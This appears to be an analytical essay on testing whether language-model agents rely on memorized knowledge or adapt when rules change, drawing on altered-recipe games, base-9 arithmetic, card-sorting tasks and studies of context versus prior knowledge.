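The strongest evidence on how leading 2026 models learn unfamiliar recipes comes from outside Minecraft. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 20 new text games with hidden rules, two of which involve discovering recipes. In GemForge, players combine materials into gems, then combine the gems into more valuable ones. A wrong pair produces worthless slag. In PrimordialSoup, players discover chemical reactions and make molecules with limited resources.

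Agents played each of these two games five times in a row and could use what they had learned in earlier rounds. The table shows their best score out of 100, averaged over three separate trials. OpenCode and Claude Code are the programs that connected the models to the games.

| Player | GemForge | PrimordialSoup | All 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 99.9 | 100.0 | 84.3 |
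| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 93.9 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 50.1 | 61.8 | 80.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 38.0 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 32.1 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in every PrimordialSoup trial but averaged only 38.0 in GemForge, so neither game alone is a good measure of how well it learns recipes. The program running the model also matters. Opus 5 scored nearly three times as high in GemForge with Claude Code as with OpenCode, although there were only three trials and the OpenCode scores varied widely. A poor result with altered Minecraft recipes could likewise be due as much to the program as to the model.

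The human scores in the table are also higher than a typical player's, because they come from the best of 21 to 30 people in each game. Across the 20 games, all participants averaged 43.6, well below all four agents.

Some agents in GemForge stopped searching too early. After one failed combination, Opus 5 in OpenCode concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems" and went back to a plan that earned about 54% of the maximum score. In another run, Opus 5 used a method that rewrites its instructions after each game. After it combined jade with opal and got slag, the new instructions ruled out a range of combinations it had never tested, and its score stayed at about 10% of the maximum.

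Neither agent could have learned these false rules from a wiki, because the game was new. Both agents inferred the rules from too little evidence and then acted on them. An agent that keeps repeating a failed approach in altered Minecraft might be doing the same, so the record of its earlier attempts matters as well as its prior knowledge.

Some of the other games contradict ordinary expectations. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard does not. But Li and colleagues have no matching version where working hard leads to the promotion, so we can't tell from their scores how much the conflict with prior beliefs slowed the agents down.

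## What a fall in performance does and does not show

Researchers often take a lower score under altered rules as evidence that a model was reciting. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), for example, reports that a seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with counterfactual rules, and concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge". But "consistently" doesn't fit well with a model that still got about two-fifths of the altered problems right, and the drop could have other causes.

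### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this test outside Minecraft, pairing 11 ordinary tasks with altered versions that call for the same kind of reasoning. The altered chess task, for instance, swaps the starting positions of the knights and bishops. The prompt states the new rule, so the model doesn't have to discover it. A model with a general method should do about as well on both versions if they are equally hard.

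One of the pairs is two-digit addition in base 10 and base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. GPT-4 got all 1,000 sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% right in base 9.

Misunderstanding what base 9 means explains little of GPT-4's drop in performance. Wu and colleagues tested its understanding with a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer differs between versions of the task. For base 9, they asked for the next number in a sequence (30 comes after 28), and GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly.

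The model did better in base 8 (82.3%) and base 16 (63.0%), which are common in computing, than in base 9 or base 11 (38.4%). Sums in base 8 and base 9 are about equally hard, so this difference is better evidence of dependence on training data than the drop from base 10.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models they tested have some general ability but also rely on methods tied to the familiar version of a task. They acknowledge that they couldn't always make the altered version equally difficult. In one task, for example, the model has to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then convert the note, which takes an extra step.

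This version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful, though a comprehension check can miss difficulties with other parts of the task.

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how a model may do worse on an altered task for reasons other than reliance on memory. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the model has to change "i j k l" in the same way. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 on versions with a shuffled alphabet, to separate reasoning from recitation. GPT-4 later did badly on shuffled puzzles that involved larger steps through the alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that GPT-4 did badly because it had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list. When it could run code to count, it solved the puzzles about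 as well as people did.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) added comprehension checks to puzzles of this kind, such as asking which letter comes next in the new alphabet. A model could pass that check and still miscount when it has to move several places.

### Other explanations and how to test them

An agent in Minecraft can fail in more ways than a model doing arithmetic. The table lists five explanations for a lower score other than reciting recipes from memory, with a control for each.

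| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The altered world is harder to explore | Match the length of the route and the rarity of the materials |
| The feedback is too sparse to identify the new rule | Supply the rules in the prompt, or compare the agent with a systematic search that gets the same feedback |
| The controller fails | Use a perfect controller |
| Item names hint at the old materials | Give the items invented names |
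| It is sensible to trust a recipe that usually works | Warn the agent that recipes may have changed, and count only repeats after fair failures |

If a stone pickaxe requires coal instead of cobblestone, even a player who knows the new recipe may need longer to make one, because finding coal takes more exploration than finding stone. Granite would be a closer match for cobblestone because it is a common rock. Researchers can also give a planner the correct recipes in both the original and altered games and compare how many steps it takes in each.

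Suppose the new recipe could use any of ten materials and any of three actions, and the agent's only feedback is whether each attempt worked. A systematic search through the 30 combinations would take 15.5 attempts on average. An agent with only four attempts would succeed about 13% of the time, however well it reasoned.

Supplying the rules removes the need to search, as in the Mars test, but an agent can still lose track of what is happening in the game. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well models could predict the responses of small software services, such as a bank ledger, after a change to their code or data. The prompt always described the change. Four models predicted 54% to 62% of the affected responses exactly when the prompt also gave the correct responses to recent requests, and 23% to 29% when it did not.

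In the standard game, Lee and colleagues' adapted version of ADAM learned about 10% of the 67 goals with STEVE-1 as its controller and about 60% with hand-written code. No recipe had changed, so a different controller can produce a gap of about 50 points without any conflict between memory and the game.

**Names.** People also depend on what objects appear to be. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), nearly all players of a simple game fetched a key before going to the door. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 did. Misleading pictures slowed players even more than plain blocks did.

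Renaming the items in an altered Minecraft world would test for the same effect. If the agent did better with invented names than with the usual ones, its old associations were probably hurting its performance.

In CTE-Bench, renaming the identifiers in the code lowered the score of one model, Kimi K2.5, by only 2.7 points. Familiar names evidently mattered little in that test, but names in software rarely describe an object's materials as clearly as "stone pickaxe" does.

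Suppose an agent assigns a 99% probability to the standard recipe still applying. Its estimates also account for the controller, which makes a correct recipe fail one time in five, while a wrong recipe always fails. Each failure of the standard recipe then cuts the odds that it still applies to a fifth of their previous value.

| Failures so far | Probability that the standard recipe is correct |
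|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 10 | about 0.001% |

Trying cobblestone again after one or two failures is therefore reasonable, but continuing after ten is not. The calculation treats the failures as independent. If all ten had a single cause, such as a faulty crafting table, they would be weaker evidence against the recipe.

### Two agents with the same score

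In an invented example, two agents, A and B, each try to make ten items. The only change to the recipes is that the stone pickaxe takes coal instead of cobblestone. Both agents make the other nine items, but each tries the pickaxe 11 times and fails, so each scores nine out of ten.

Agent A uses three cobblestone and two sticks every time. Agent B starts with the same recipe but replaces the cobblestone with a different material on each later attempt. By the end it has tried ten of the 14 possible replacements, but not coal.

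| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Items made | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Attempts at the pickaxe | 11 | 11 |
| Different recipes tried | 1 | 11 |
| Repeats of a failed recipe, after the first failure | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

If the test continued, B would find coal within four more attempts, but A would never find it unless it changed its approach. The score doesn't show this difference because it records only whether each agent made the pickaxe. The log shows that A kept using a recipe that had failed ten times, while B kept the parts that were still plausible and searched for the rest.

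Psychologists use a similar measure in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number. The person must infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without notice. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted the test for language models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They measured how often the model chose a rule that feedback had already ruled out, counting only turns on which there was at least one such rule. Agent A's rate on the equivalent measure is 100%, and Agent B's is zero.

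Some models make errors more like B's. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. DeepSeek-R1 tried existing combinations less often than earlier models did. It tried more new combinations that failed than people did, but no more that worked. This suggests poor search rather than persistence with old answers.

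Even A's log doesn't show whether the cobblestone recipe came from training, the item's name, the prompt or outdated error messages. Asking the model for the recipe before play helps narrow this down. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) takes this approach with models that write code. It records a model's answer to a question before adding conflicting information to the prompt, then checks whether the new answer matches the original answer, the added information or neither.

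The same method would work for recipes. If the model's answer before play was "cobblestone" and the agent kept using cobblestone, the error would fit reliance on memory. If the agent used iron, which is in neither the standard nor the altered recipe, the error may reflect a guess or confusion. The method could also be applied to the base-9 test. For 25 + 36, where the correct answer is 62, an answer of 61 suggests base-10 addition, while 52 suggests a failure to carry. But Wu and colleagues report only the share of correct answers for arithmetic.

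The score also depends on which items it includes. In CTE-Bench, most responses stay the same, so a program that ignored every change would still predict 75.7% of all responses correctly. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 75.1%. On the responses that did change, the program scored zero and DeepSeek scored 61.2%. If an altered-recipe test averages over many unchanged items, an agent that never adapts could likewise score as well as one that does.

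### When models follow the text over their memory

Some studies measure this conflict directly, with a false statement in the prompt and a question about it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a text shifts a model's answers. Their persuasion score is

ψ = Σ p(a | text, question) × log [p(a | text, question) / p(a | question)]

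The sum runs over every possible answer a. A score of zero means the text made no difference. Suppose a model gives cobblestone a 90% chance of being the right ingredient and coal 10%, and a recipe book changes this to 20% and 80%. With natural logarithms, the book's persuasion score is about 1.36. The average score over many texts measures how easily text sways the model on that question.

Du and colleagues used 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's official language is, and asked each about both real and invented names. When the questions were open-ended, text in the prompt swayed the answers of Pythia-6.9b, an open model, significantly less for real names than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds. The text's influence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with how often a fact appeared in the training data. If recipes follow the same pattern, the recipe for a stone pickaxe will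 be harder to override than one for an obscure item, and a test that changes only well-known recipes will make a model look more dependent on memory than it is across all recipes.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Replacing the single false statement with a coherent passage made every model more likely to give the answer in the text. An agent might therefore be more likely to follow an altered recipe when it is part of a full guide than when it is a single line.

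The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. Replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally relies on memory or on the text.

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without the false statements. Some small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt included a false one, but they couldn't give the real author without the false statement either.

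*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts that change over time or that people dispute were harder to override with text, and that these traits predicted a model's resistance better than a fact's popularity did. Minecraft recipes rarely change, so by this measure they should be fairly easy to override.

All these results apply more directly to recipe books than to play, because a model can read in a book that the recipe now uses coal, while a failed attempt with cobblestone only rules out the old recipe.

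### People make similar errors

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on three kinds of logic problem. Both did better when the content of a problem supported the correct inference. The argument "All rocks float; granite is a rock; so granite floats" is valid, but someone who knows that granite sinks may be tempted to reject it.

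A model that does worse when a pickaxe recipe is changed to require coal may therefore be showing a bias that people share. The drop in its score shows that what the model already believes affects its reasoning, but the model may still be able to reason, as people can despite the same bias.

Human results also help show how hard the altered task is. Wu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that people might do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but could solve them with enough time. The skilled players in Mars did adapt, so an agent's failure there can't be explained by the rules being impossible to learn.

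### Recovery after enough feedback

Hard exploration, sparse feedback and reasonable trust in the old recipe can all explain why an agent starts slowly. Someone who thinks the model is reciting recipes from memory can accept this and still argue that a flexible reasoner should eventually recover. These explanations are much less convincing if the agent keeps making the same mistake after many failures that gave it a fair chance to learn that the recipe had changed.

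Models sometimes recover. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 38.6% of the base-9 sums right, and 88.4% after seeing 16 worked examples, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap and the slowing gains from further examples. But the examples closed most of the original gap without further training, so GPT-4 could use a better method once it had seen one. However, worked examples provide much more information than a message that an attempt failed.

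Card-sorting tasks give feedback that is closer to binary, and their results have changed over time. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models were much less accurate than people, and that they didn't follow the old rule by mistake any less often as they saw more of the new one. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model except DeepSeek made more errors by following the old rule than in other ways, while people made more of the other errors.

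Not all language models fail to recover. Haznitrama and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants when given text descriptions of the cards. Weaker models working from images still returned to rejected rules or drifted away from the right one.

Card sorting is an easier test than an altered recipe because it has only three or four possible rules, and the model picked up the old rule earlier in the same session, not in training. A model that stops sorting by colour after a few errors might still be slow to abandon a recipe it has read thousands of times. But if a model keeps sorting by colour despite the errors, it must have a problem with updating that doesn't come from memorized facts, and the same problem could affect it in Minecraft.

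### The agent and the model inside it

An agent can recover without its language model changing its answer. XENON adapts as a system because fixed rules correct its graph, and it did much worse when the model had to make the corrections.

The model's weights stay the same while these agents play. For the model to update therefore means that it gives a different answer when the prompt contains new evidence. Researchers could test this after an agent has learned the coal recipe by asking the model for the ingredients in three ways:

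- **With no record of play.** The model will probably answer "cobblestone", because nothing in the prompt reflects the change.
- **With the raw log of attempts.** If the model answers "coal", it has drawn the right conclusion from the evidence.
- **With the corrected graph.** If the model answers "coal", it has read and used a conclusion that the program reached.

Only the raw log tests whether the model can revise a recipe by itself, and the difficulty of that test depends on what the log contains. A log that includes a successful attempt with coal nearly reveals the answer, as ADAM's records did for GPT-4-turbo. A log of failed attempts with cobblestone makes the test harder, and a good answer would propose a different material rather than confidently name coal.

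An agent's failure can also give a wrong impression of its model. The Crafter agent's skill library kept no failed plans, so the model had no chance to learn from them in later episodes.

Whether the model or a fixed program corrects the recipe matters for predicting what will happen when the same model runs in a different agent, which may lack that program. It doesn't matter to someone who only needs a working agent. The distinction is less clear if the model writes its own notes, selects which failures to record and reads the notes before the next attempt, because the notes are outside the model but the model corrected them.
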